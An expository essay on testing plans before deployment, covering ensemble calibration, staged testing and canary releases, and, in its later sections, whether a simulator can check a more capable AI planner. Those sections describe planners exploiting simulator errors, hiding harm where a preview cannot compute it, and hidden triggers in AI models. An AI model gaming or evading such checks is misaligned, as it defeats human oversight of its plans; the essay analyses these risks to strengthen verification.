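An ensemble is well calibrated if outcomes fall within its ranges as often as predicted. Forecasters often check this with the spread-skill ratio, which divides the typical spread of the members by the typical error of their average. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) notes that a ratio of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for good calibration. An ensemble that spreads too widely on calm days and too narrowly on stormy ones can still score 1 overall.

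Recent weather models that learn from data show that the spread depends heavily on how developers train them. One common training score is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}|x_i - x| - \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i - x_j|$$

where the $x_i$ are the forecasts, $x$ is the outcome and lower is better. The first term penalizes distance from the outcome, and the second rewards spread. If the temperature turns out to be 14°C, two forecasts of 10°C score 4, while forecasts of 8°C and 12°C score 3. If it turns out to be 10°C, the identical pair scores 0 and the spread pair scores 1. A model trained on this score therefore gains by being as uncertain as its record warrants. In *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), an ensemble trained this way was much closer to the right spread than one trained to remove noise from images of the weather, which was overconfident for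 many variables.

Developers can also correct the spread afterwards. *Xaurora* (2026) widened its ensemble to match past errors, which improved its scores by up to 15%, with the largest gains at short range. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) has a ratio near 1 overall but is somewhat overconfident between about one and eight days ahead, perhaps because its developers did not vary the starting state.

Even a good ensemble leaves some risk outside its range. *Vernier* (2026) produces 64 forecasts of local weather. If they were perfectly calibrated, the real wind would exceed all 64 in one hour out of 65, or 1.5% of the time. It did so in 2.6% of hours. If a crane could withstand the strongest wind in the 64 forecasts but nothing stronger, a planned lift would pass in all of them, and the real wind would still be too strong about one time in 40.

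Weather forecasters can achieve this because they find out every day whether they were right. Epidemic forecasters have had less practice, and people change their behaviour during an outbreak. From 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined forecasts from dozens of teams. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed its forecasts of deaths, and *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) assessed its forecasts of cases. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* assessed a smaller ensemble's forecasts of admissions in England.

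| Ensemble forecast | Intended coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 1 to 4 weeks ahead | 95% | 90% |
| US deaths, during some waves | 95% | Below 80% |
| US cases, 1 week ahead, November 2020 | 95% | Below 50% |
| English hospital admissions, 14 days ahead | 90% | 76% |

Combining the models improved the predictions of deaths. The ensemble had 39% less error than a simple baseline that assumed no change, and it was the only one of 28 models whose 50% and 95% ranges contained the outcome close to 50% and 95% of the time. Three of the individual models had 95% ranges that contained the outcome less than 35% of the time.

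The ensemble did worst when people most needed a warning. The models tended to forecast too few deaths as a wave grew and too many as it fell. Because they shared these errors, combining them could not correct them. Case forecasts failed in the same way during the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing them in December 2021. An average coverage of 90% adds little safety if most of the misses come at the start of each wave.

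### Searching for the case that fails

Varying a model at random is a slow way to find a rare failure, so search programs such as S-TaLiRo use the result of each run to choose the next. An engineer writes down a requirement, for example that a robot must stay at least half a metre from any person. Each run then has a margin, which in this example is the smallest distance reached minus half a metre. The program changes the starting positions, speeds or delays, keeps the changes that reduce the margin, and stops when the margin falls below zero.

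A program that searches for failures can, in a few hundred runs, find a failure that random sampling would probably miss. The search doesn't show how likely that failure is, and someone has to check that it isn't a quirk of the simulator. A search that finds no failure is also hard to interpret, because the program may have become stuck near a harmless case.

Another approach is to introduce faults deliberately. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, did this to two robot control policies in simulated scenes. They call these scenes digital twins, though the scenes do not track any particular robot with live measurements. The policies performed six tasks, such as passing a block from one hand to the other. EAST can inject eight kinds of fault, including hiding the target from the cameras, swapping two objects in the instruction, making an object slippery, delaying one arm and letting go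 before the other hand is ready. It rules out faults that make no sense for a task, then checks after each test that the fault occurred. That leaves 74 valid combinations of task, policy and fault. Each method was limited to 600 tests.

| Method | Valid runs | Runs that broke a safety rule | Distinct kinds of failure | Combinations tested with valid results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 600 | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |
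| Domain randomization | 600 | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |
| EAST | 515 | 182 | 27 | 63 |
| Random choice of valid faults | 546 | 197 | 39 | 53 to 59 |
| First fault that applies | 600 | 248 | 8 | 12 |

Domain randomization, which varies a scene's ordinary properties, exposed no violations in 600 runs, while injected faults caused violations in more than a third of runs. The two zero results may partly reflect the scoring, because neither condition contained an injected fault to which a violation could be attributed. The violations also vary in seriousness, and in one the robot only put a container down too far from the centre of a plate and later corrected the mistake. But 82 of EAST's 182 unsafe runs still completed the task, so a preview that checked only for task completion would have passed them.

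EAST covered the most combinations, but choosing valid faults at random found more kinds of failure. The crudest method had the most unsafe runs but kept finding the same few problems. Sensible testing would therefore include both a systematic pass, so that the approver knows what has been tried, and some random faults. EAST fixes its list of tests in advance, so adding a search that uses early failures to choose later tests might improve it. Tian and colleagues have not yet compared the results with a physical robot. People chose the eight kinds of fault, so the method covers only dangers that somebody thought of.

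### What agreement and disagreement are worth

Abramowitz and colleagues warn that agreement among models that depend on one another might not mean that a result is robust. The objection applies to any preview that relies on a unanimous pass. Suppose that 10% of harmful plans work through a mechanism that every available model omits, and that each model independently catches 80% of the rest. The chance that all $N$ models miss a harmful plan is

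$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^N$$

One model misses 28% of harmful plans, three miss about 11%, and twenty still miss 10%. If each model wrongly flags 5% of safe plans and a single flag is enough to reject a plan, three models reject 14% of safe plans and twenty reject 64%. Under these assumptions, the second and third models are well worth adding, but the next seventeen mostly add false alarms.

Disagreement between models is useful even if agreement proves little. When two models give opposite verdicts on the same plan, at least one is wrong, and the approver learns this before the plan is carried out. There is some evidence that disagreement also shows where the models are least reliable. Knutti and colleagues found that climate models' temperature errors tended to be largest where the models differed most. However, narrow ranges in the COVID-19 forecasts did not guarantee accuracy at the start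 of a wave.

So when the models disagree about a plan, it makes sense to investigate before deciding whether to reject it. The dam operator's models disagree about where the rain will fall, and radar may settle that within an hour or two. The mine's models would disagree about friction, which one test at an effort of 10 would expose.

Agreement between models is more useful when they differ on the assumption in doubt. If the mine needed only 4 units of work at an effort of 10, the model without friction would forecast 5.6 and an accurate model with friction would forecast 4.3. Both forecasts exceed 4, so the plan would pass in both models and the approver would no longer need to know which was right about friction. Twenty models without friction that all forecast 5.6 would not show that the plan also works with friction.

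## What can be tested between simulation and full live operation?

If every available model leaves out the same thing, only testing against the real system can reveal it. Engineers can do this in stages, replacing simulated parts with real ones and letting a plan or policy affect more of the live system only after it has done well at the previous stage.

| Stage | What becomes real | What stays simulated or absent | Harm possible |
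|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The control program | The device it runs on and everything it controls | None outside the computer, if the sandbox holds |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The controller or device | The system around it | Damage to test equipment |
| Closed test site | The whole machine and its physical surroundings | The public and unplanned events | Injury to staff, damage to the machine |
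| Shadow mode | Live inputs | Any effect of the new system's actions | Leaked data, slower service |
| Canary release | Effects on a small part of the live system | Effects at full scale or after the trial | Harm to that part and whatever depends on it |
| Full operation | Everything | Nothing | Harm to everyone the system reaches |

The stages between simulation and full live operation don't have a strict order. A driverless car on a test track has real effects but only in staged situations, while in shadow mode it meets real situations that it can't affect.

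### Real controllers on a simulated grid

Software-in-the-loop testing connects the actual control program to a simulator. It can expose a mistake in the code, but not a slow processor or a badly wired sensor. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds the physical controller. For a grid controller, the simulator computes the voltages that the controller would measure, and electronics turn them into real signals. The controller's commands then go back into the simulator, which computes the next voltages.

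The simulator in this loop has to run in real time. If it advances in steps of 50 microseconds but needs 60 microseconds to compute each one, the controller is responding to a grid that changes more slowly than a real one would. Engineers often simplify the simulated grid to make it fast enough, so a test with a more realistic controller may have a less realistic network.

The National HVDC Centre in Scotland tests the controls of high-voltage direct-current links this way. It keeps copies of the links' control cabinets and connects them to simulated networks, so engineers can try a software update or recreate a fault without touching the links. Power hardware-in-the-loop adds amplifiers that drive real current through the equipment. NREL, the US laboratory behind the grid twin, can do this at megawatt scale.

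Such tests address the kind of error behind Brazil's 2023 blackout, because a real inverter responds with its true delay and limits, whatever its owner's model predicts. But they can't correct errors in the simulated part. If one real inverter on a test bench interacts with a thousand simulated ones, the result still depends on the simulator's model of the others.

### Test tracks and the UN's combined method

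Closed-track tests use a real car and a real road, but the pedestrians are dummies and the other drivers follow instructions. UN guidance on automated driving therefore combines several kinds of evidence. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a French transport ministry document, describes an approach that combines audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions. Slides published by ITU (2021), the UN's telecommunications agency, show that the working group had subgroups for similar categories, plus one for scenarios.

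Simulation, track tests and driving on public roads can be used to check one another. A developer might simulate 10,000 versions of a child running into the road, then repeat twenty on a track with a dummy to see whether the braking distances match. Driving on public roads may then reveal situations the developer had not included. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's vehicle forum adopted revised guidelines for this combined method in 2023, when the work was still in a "pre-regulatory phase".

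### What shadow mode cannot show

In shadow mode, a new system receives live inputs and its outputs are recorded but not acted on. GitHub, which hosts software projects, published a tool called Scientist for testing new code this way. It runs the old and new versions on the same request, compares the results and always returns the old version's answer. This works well for checks such as whether a user may open a file, where the two answers should match. It is dangerous for code that changes anything, since running both versions of a payment could charge the customer twice.

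Shadow mode is much less informative when actions affect what happens next. Suppose a driverless system in shadow mode would have pulled out in front of a van, but the human driver waited. The recording shows the van passing at a steady speed, so it can't show whether the van would have braked. If a grid controller in shadow mode recommends opening a line, the meters still show the flows with that line closed. Likewise, a shop's customers respond to the prices they see, not to those a new pricing program would have set.

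In shadow mode, the new system's errors also don't build up, because the old system stays in control. For example, a steering program might drift 2 cm to the left every second. While a human driver holds the lane, the program's error each second is only 2 cm. If the program were steering, the car would be a metre off course after 50 seconds.

### Reusing records of the old system

One partial remedy is to start a simulation from a recorded situation and let the new system act in it. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of such methods. The simplest compares the new system's choices with the recording. More complex ones recreate the sensor data and simulate road users who react to what the car does. A recording is reliable only until the new system does something different from the original car, because a recorded cyclist will still respond to what the original car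 did. A simulated cyclist can react to the new system, but this requires a model of how cyclists react.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, used recorded situations to study fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo reports that its system avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is a practical way to study crashes that are rare and too dangerous to stage, although the second figure depends on how the simulated drivers behave.

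Off-policy evaluation instead estimates a new policy's results from records of an old one, without a simulator. Most methods reweight the recorded cases to allow for the difference between the policies. For single decisions, the importance-weighted estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a recorded situation, $a_i$ is the action taken and $r_i$ is the result. The fraction is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. If the new policy would take an action five times as often as the old one would, each recorded result of that action counts five times.

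Suppose the online shop's old system approved a random 10% of refund requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. Of 1,000 requests, 30 of the 100 automatic decisions were wrong, as were 90 of the 900 staff decisions. The new policy would approve half of all requests automatically. Each automatic mistake has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each staff mistake has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The new policy's estimated error rate is (30 × 5 + 90 × 0.56)/1,000, or about 20%.

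The shop could get this estimate without approving any extra refunds only because the old system had already approved some claims automatically, which provided results to reweight. Long plans are harder to evaluate this way because the weights of successive decisions multiply. Ten decisions with a weight of 5 each give one run a weight of nearly 10 million, enough to outweigh all the other runs in the records. The estimate also depends on customers behaving as they did before. Once they learn that half of all claims are approved unchecked, some will make more claims.

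Some methods fit a model of the environment to the records, which again risks errors if the model is wrong. Others use such a model to reduce the noise in the reweighted estimate. According to Qi and colleagues, training a policy only on recorded data avoids the risks of live experiments, but the policy may behave unpredictably if live conditions differ even slightly from the records.

### Canary releases and the 3/n bound

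In a canary release, operators apply a change to a small part of the live system and check for harm before extending it. A software company might send 1% of requests to the new version, compare the two versions' error rates over the same hours, and then either raise the share or return all requests to the old version. Microsoft releases changes to its Azure cloud in special canary regions first and then in progressively busier ones, with checks in between. It also pairs regions and avoids updating both at once, so customers with a copy in each still have one that hasn't changed.

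How much does a clean trial establish? If each independent trial fails with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This is the same 95% upper bound on the failure rate as for simulation runs without harm.

The same arithmetic gives the length of a canary release. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing within about 3,000 requests. If the service handles 1,000 requests a second and the canary receives 1% of them, it reaches 3,000 requests in five minutes. About three requests fail in that time, compared with 300 if everyone had received the new version.

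The calculation assumes that the old version never fails. If one request in 1,000 already fails and the change doubles that rate, 3,000 requests will produce about six errors instead of three. Even without the change, six or more errors would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The operator would need roughly 16,000 requests to detect the difference reliably.

Fixed plans can also be tested with a canary. Suppose the shop wants to delete 40,000 inactive customers. It could delete 1,000 first, wait for the overnight jobs to finish and look for damage. If it finds none, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.3%, which would still allow harm to about 117 of the remaining 39,000. The shop should choose the 1,000 at random, because a batch of the oldest accounts, for example, may predate whatever feature causes the trouble.

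### Harms that clean trials miss

The bound covers only failures that appear during the trial. Suppose a new version slowly uses up memory and crashes each machine after three days. A canary that handles ten requests a second for one day will complete 864,000 requests without an error. This gives a bound of about 3.5 failures per million requests, which is correct for that day. If the operator then updates all the other machines within an hour, they will crash within an hour of one another. The canary machines will crash a day earlier, which gives the operator useful warning if someone is still monitoring them.

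Other harms appear only at scale. On 20 December 2025, a power failure left nearly a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights, without electricity. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

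Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars. An example with invented request rates shows how fleet size alone can cause such a failure. Suppose each car asks for help after every ten minutes of driving, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. With 100 cars, at most ten requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. With 1,000 cars, the staff can keep only about 200 moving, since 200 moving cars already produce 20 requests a minute. The other 800 are stopped at any given moment. A canary test with 100 cars would not have revealed this problem, however many signals they crossed.

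The robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, published an account of these jams and pointed out that clearing one can require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. The $3/n$ formula also assumes that the cars are independent.

A single irreversible act allows at most one trial. If it succeeds, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, but the act is already over. A central bank can't try a new interest rate on 1% of the economy, and a town can't order one street to evacuate without the others hearing. Smaller versions of an act are informative only if they would fail for the same reasons as the full one.

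### How many miles show that a car is safe?

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive if road driving were the only evidence of their safety. Their benchmarks were the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
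|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, if there are no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The true rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below the benchmark, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row uses the $3/n$ bound in reverse, to find how many miles are needed to show that the failure rate is below a given level. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers also need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and that some uncertainty will remain even then.

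Commercial fleets have since driven enough miles to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By the company's figures, they had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers on comparable roads would have had about 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent. The company has published the data behind these comparisons. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the US road safety institute IIHS, found a 68% lower crash rate over about 50 million miles. It counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt, so the two percentages measure different things.

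There is still too little evidence on deaths. At the 2013 rate, 271 million miles of ordinary driving would involve about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the first row of the table. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes, and for now counts them together with serious injuries.

Its total also combines many versions of the software. Human drivers on the same roads have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash before its own record was enough to show that it was no worse. The record is also little evidence of how the cars would perform in other conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow.

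A researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that how much we can conclude from safe miles also depends on the evidence we had beforehand. Suppose engineers think a car is either almost incapable of killing anyone or twice as deadly as a human driver. If they start with a 10% probability that it is twice as deadly, 100 million miles without a death reduce this to about 1%, but if they start at 50%, the same miles reduce it only to about 10%. Careful simulation and track tests can justify the lower starting figure, so the same road miles leave the engineers more confident that the car is safe.

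### Adding simulated runs to a few real trials

Real trials are expensive, so researchers combine them with simulated ones to learn more from each. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* corrects a simulated score by the average difference between paired real and simulated trials. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulated ones, the method reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval for a robot's score from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale of 0 to 1. Without a simulator, testers would have needed about a third more real trials to get an interval that narrow.

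Luo and colleagues improve on the simple correction by giving the simulator an adjustable weight, $\beta$:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\beta x_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta x'_j$$

Here $y_i$ and $x_i$ are the real and simulated results of the $n$ paired trials, and $x'_j$ are the results of $k$ extra simulated runs. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate, compared with that of $n$ real trials alone, is

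$$1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and simulated runs are plentiful, 100 paired trials are as informative as about 530 real ones. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth only 133. When the correlation is low, the best $\beta$ is close to zero, so a poor simulator can't make the estimate worse, as it can with the simple correction.

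However, the testers have to estimate $\beta$ and the variance from the same few trials, so the interval can be too narrow. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* reports signs of this in its experiments and prefers intervals that are valid for any number of trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also uses intervals of this kind. To get 95% confidence overall, it allows a 4.5% chance of error in the correction and 0.5% in the simulated average. The correction gets the larger share because it depends on a few trials that are harder to run, whereas more simulated runs can easily narrow the other part.

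All these methods estimate an average, and Luo and colleagues stress that developers must also measure rare extremes and test for known kinds of failure. If none of 50 paired trials ends in a collision, in simulation or in reality, the correction for collisions is zero and the combined estimate is the simulator's own collision rate. If the simulator leaves out whatever causes the collisions, that rate will be zero too, while the real one could be as high as 6%.

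## Can a simulator check the plans of a planner more capable than itself?

Small live trials can correct a simulator's forecasts, but an all-or-nothing plan can't be tested this way. The approver then depends on the simulator, and an AI planner may understand the system better than the people who built the simulator. A simple simulator can still check such a planner's plan if it includes every mechanism that the plan triggers. But a capable planner is more likely to use mechanisms that the simulator lacks, and choosing plans by their simulated scores favours the ones that the simulator gets wrong.

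### What a checker can do without intelligence

A program that computes power flows needs the right equations and line data to check an AI planner's proposal to open a particular line. It doesn't need the planner's reasoning. However sophisticated that reasoning is, the program will show an overload if opening the line would overload another.

Checking can also be much easier than finding. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes some searching, but anyone can check 89 × 97 with one multiplication. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes similar "certificates" for control systems, which are far cheaper to check than to find. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step and so proves that a system settles down. In the steam-heated tank, once the valve is off its limit, each step multiplies the temperature error $e$ by $1-r$, where $r$ is the ratio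 of the steam's real effect to its modelled one, so

$$V = e^2, \qquad V_{\text{next}} = (1-r)^2\,V$$

$V$ falls whenever $r$ is between 0 and 2. One line of algebra proves this for every pipe in that range, fouled or clean, which no number of simulation runs could do. The proof doesn't cover a heat leak, because the equation has no term for one.

Emulation can reveal effects that nobody explicitly modeled. Suppose a plan sends a server an unusually long message, and an unknown flaw in the server's software lets such a message overwrite part of its memory. An abstract model in which the server receives messages and replies will show a normal reply, while a faithful copy of the server will crash or give the sender control, as the real one would. The testers don't need to know about the flaw in advance or be as skilled as the planner that found it.

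*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes a 1997 competition in which students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One entry, a neural network produced by simulated evolution, made a move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs expanded their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. A simulator containing only the game's rules would have shown a wasted move and missed the crash, which appeared only when the opponents' actual programs ran.

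Emulation also has limits that a strong planner could exploit. A plan can install a program that does nothing until it receives a certain password, and a preview without the password won't show what the program does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that someone can hide such a trigger inside an AI model so that it is cryptographically hard to detect. An emulator also reproduces a machine only down to some level of detail. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. An emulator that executes every instruction correctly can miss this because the effect comes from the chip's electronics.

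### Plans that work through something the simulator lacks

Search methods with no understanding of physics have already found mechanisms that their designers never considered. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe how Bird and Layzell used simulated evolution to configure a real circuit. They wanted it to produce a steady 25 kHz signal without the capacitors that a circuit normally needs to keep time. The evolved circuit scored almost perfectly, but it was a radio receiver. It amplified radio waves from nearby computers, which were stable enough to pass the two-millisecond test. A circuit simulator would almost certainly not have included those computers, so it would have shown no signal.

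A planner that understands physics could presumably find such mechanisms faster than blind search. It might also recognise them as unwanted, but the simulator gives it no reason to avoid them. A simulator can penalise a plan only for harms it can compute. If two plans have equal benefits and equally bad side effects, the plan whose side effects the simulator omits will score higher.

### The optimizer's curse

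Choosing the highest score causes trouble even when the simulator's errors are random and the planner is honest. Imagine 100 plans that are all worth exactly zero, and a simulator that scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The best score is below $x$ only if all 100 are, so

$$P(\text{best score} \le x) = \Phi(x)^{100}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one score is below $x$. The best score averages about 2.5, yet the plan behind it is worth no more than the other 99. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. With three plans the best score averages 0.85, and with a million it averages about 4.9. A planner that searches more widely therefore makes the same simulator more misleading.

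The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to adjust the scores by Bayesian methods. If the true values of the plans vary around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and the simulator's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate for a plan with score $x$ is

$$\hat v = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu)$$

When all the plans are equally good, $\tau$ is zero and the scores don't affect the formula's result. When $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 1 and $\mu$ is zero, the best of 100 scores averages about 3.5, and the formula halves it to 1.8. Choosing by score is worthwhile in this case, although the chosen plan is worth much less than its score.

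This correction needs the right $\sigma$ for each plan. Suppose 90 of the 100 equally good plans resemble ones that engineers have tested, and the simulator's error on them is $\sigma = 0.5$. The other ten are new kinds of plan, with $\sigma = 3$. One of those ten will get the top score about 98% of the time. An approver who applies the same modest correction to every score will therefore nearly always choose a new kind of plan, for which the simulator is least accurate.

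### When harmful plans gather where the simulator is blind

A preview's measured success rate can mislead for a related reason. Suppose 1% of plans are harmful, the preview catches 95% of those, and it passes every safe plan. Out of 10,000 plans it passes 9,900 safe ones and 5 harmful ones, so by Bayes' theorem the chance that a passed plan is harmful is

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.05}{0.01\times 0.05+0.99} \approx 0.05\%$$

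This is a twentyfold improvement on approving everything. If the planner discards the 95 rejected plans, the figure stays at 0.05%. But the planner may revise them until they pass. If half of the revisions remove the harm and half only move it to where the simulator can't compute it, about 52 harmful plans pass out of 10,000, which is ten times the risk. This can happen even if the planner was trying only to satisfy the check.

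A planner that wanted to cause harm could design all 100 harmful plans from the start to exploit what the simulator leaves out. All of them would pass, and the risk would be 1%, the same as with no preview. The preview would still catch 95% of the harmful plans in its test set. That rate depends on who wrote the plans as well as on the simulator, so a rate measured on plans written by people or weaker models may not hold for a stronger planner.

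### Cases of simulator exploitation

Simulator exploitation means gaining a high score from a simulator's errors. One of the clearest examples in the collection by Lehman and colleagues comes from 1997, when Feldt used simulated evolution to develop software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. The process quickly found solutions that seemed almost perfect, but they applied a force so large that the number overflowed and sometimes became zero. The simulator scored this as a perfectly gentle stop, though it would have been dangerous in a real landing.

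In another experiment, simulated soft robots evolved bodies that the simulator checked less often. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, and the longer steps let them sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out, and they used the push to move.

Fixing an error in the simulator sometimes solves the problem. Karl Sims's simulated swimmers twitched so fast that numerical errors built up and gave them extra energy, but after he corrected such faults, creatures evolved realistic ways to move. A fix was not enough for physicists using a search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon. It first put every atom at the same point, and after they patched the model, the search's next result broke a different physical law. The physicists then gave up on the collaboration.

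Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, has produced similar results. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated hide-and-seek players that pushed ramps out through the walls of the play area. They also describe an agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained in a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what happens next in the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, but moving that way doesn't work in the real game. The agent had access to the simulator's internal state, which made the weakness easier to find.

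The collections include these stories because they are surprising, so they can't show how common exploitation is. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested for it directly and found little on one simulated task, where predicted and actual returns differed only slightly. This is probably because the controller planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

The results in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) are less reassuring. Singh trained walking policies in learned simulators and then tested them in a separate physics model. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch, using recordings that contained no falls, produced policies that fell or stood still. Singh also made 18 adjusted copies of a published simulator. All of them predicted the robot's motion better than the original over one and eight steps, but 13 produced policies that failed. The audit covers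 one robot and one gait with little data, and the physics model is itself a simulation, so the failure rates may not carry over to a real robot.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when the policies include a continuous range, a model must rate some worse policy above a better one unless it ranks all of them correctly or rates them all the same. Outside those two cases, its errors can't be limited to rating some unequal policies as equal, which would be harmless. The result holds even if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies.

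Many such reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead a planner can look before large ones become possible. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error, in any state, in the model's probability for what happens next. The model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, in opposite directions, if the planning horizon is at most

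$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ this reduces to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. The safe horizon is 11 steps when $\delta = 0.01$ and 101 steps when $\delta = 0.0001$. The formula supports using short plans with frequent measurement, as in *Dream-MPC*. But it is hard to use for approving plans because $\delta$ is the worst error anywhere. If the simulator lacks a mechanism, $\delta$ may be close to 1 in the states where that mechanism acts, which reduces the safe horizon to about two steps.

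### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for checking a stronger planner, which Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI, replaces sample runs with proofs. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the plan or system meets the specification in that model. The proof may also establish an upper limit on the probability of harm. In principle, the AI's inner workings and capability don't matter, because the verifier only has to check the proof.

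They rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. Where a model can't predict people accurately, it can allow for a range of possible behaviour. The council planning an evacuation would then have to show that its plan works whether 20% or 80% of drivers take the coast road. This avoids false precision, but if the range is very wide, hardly any plan will pass.

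The main objection, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss themselves, is that the world may be too complex to model adequately. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) holds that no amount of data makes a learned simulator a perfect copy of reality. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes from a review of the field that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety.

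Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $p$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 0.1%, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. However, $p$ is hard to know, because a value estimated from ordinary plans may be far too low for a plan selected by a wide search.

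Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a good argument that such a model could exist inside the planner, but not that the people checking the plan would have one or could understand it. They accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when a model has to include human behaviour. AI could help to write the checker's model, but people would then have to make sure that the model didn't share the planner's mistakes or hide the planner's intentions.

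Their last reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and it is an advantage over informal judgement, but explicit assumptions can still be wrong.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a programme on this idea. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple launched the programme, and its original 2024 plan was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in settings such as energy grids. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers".

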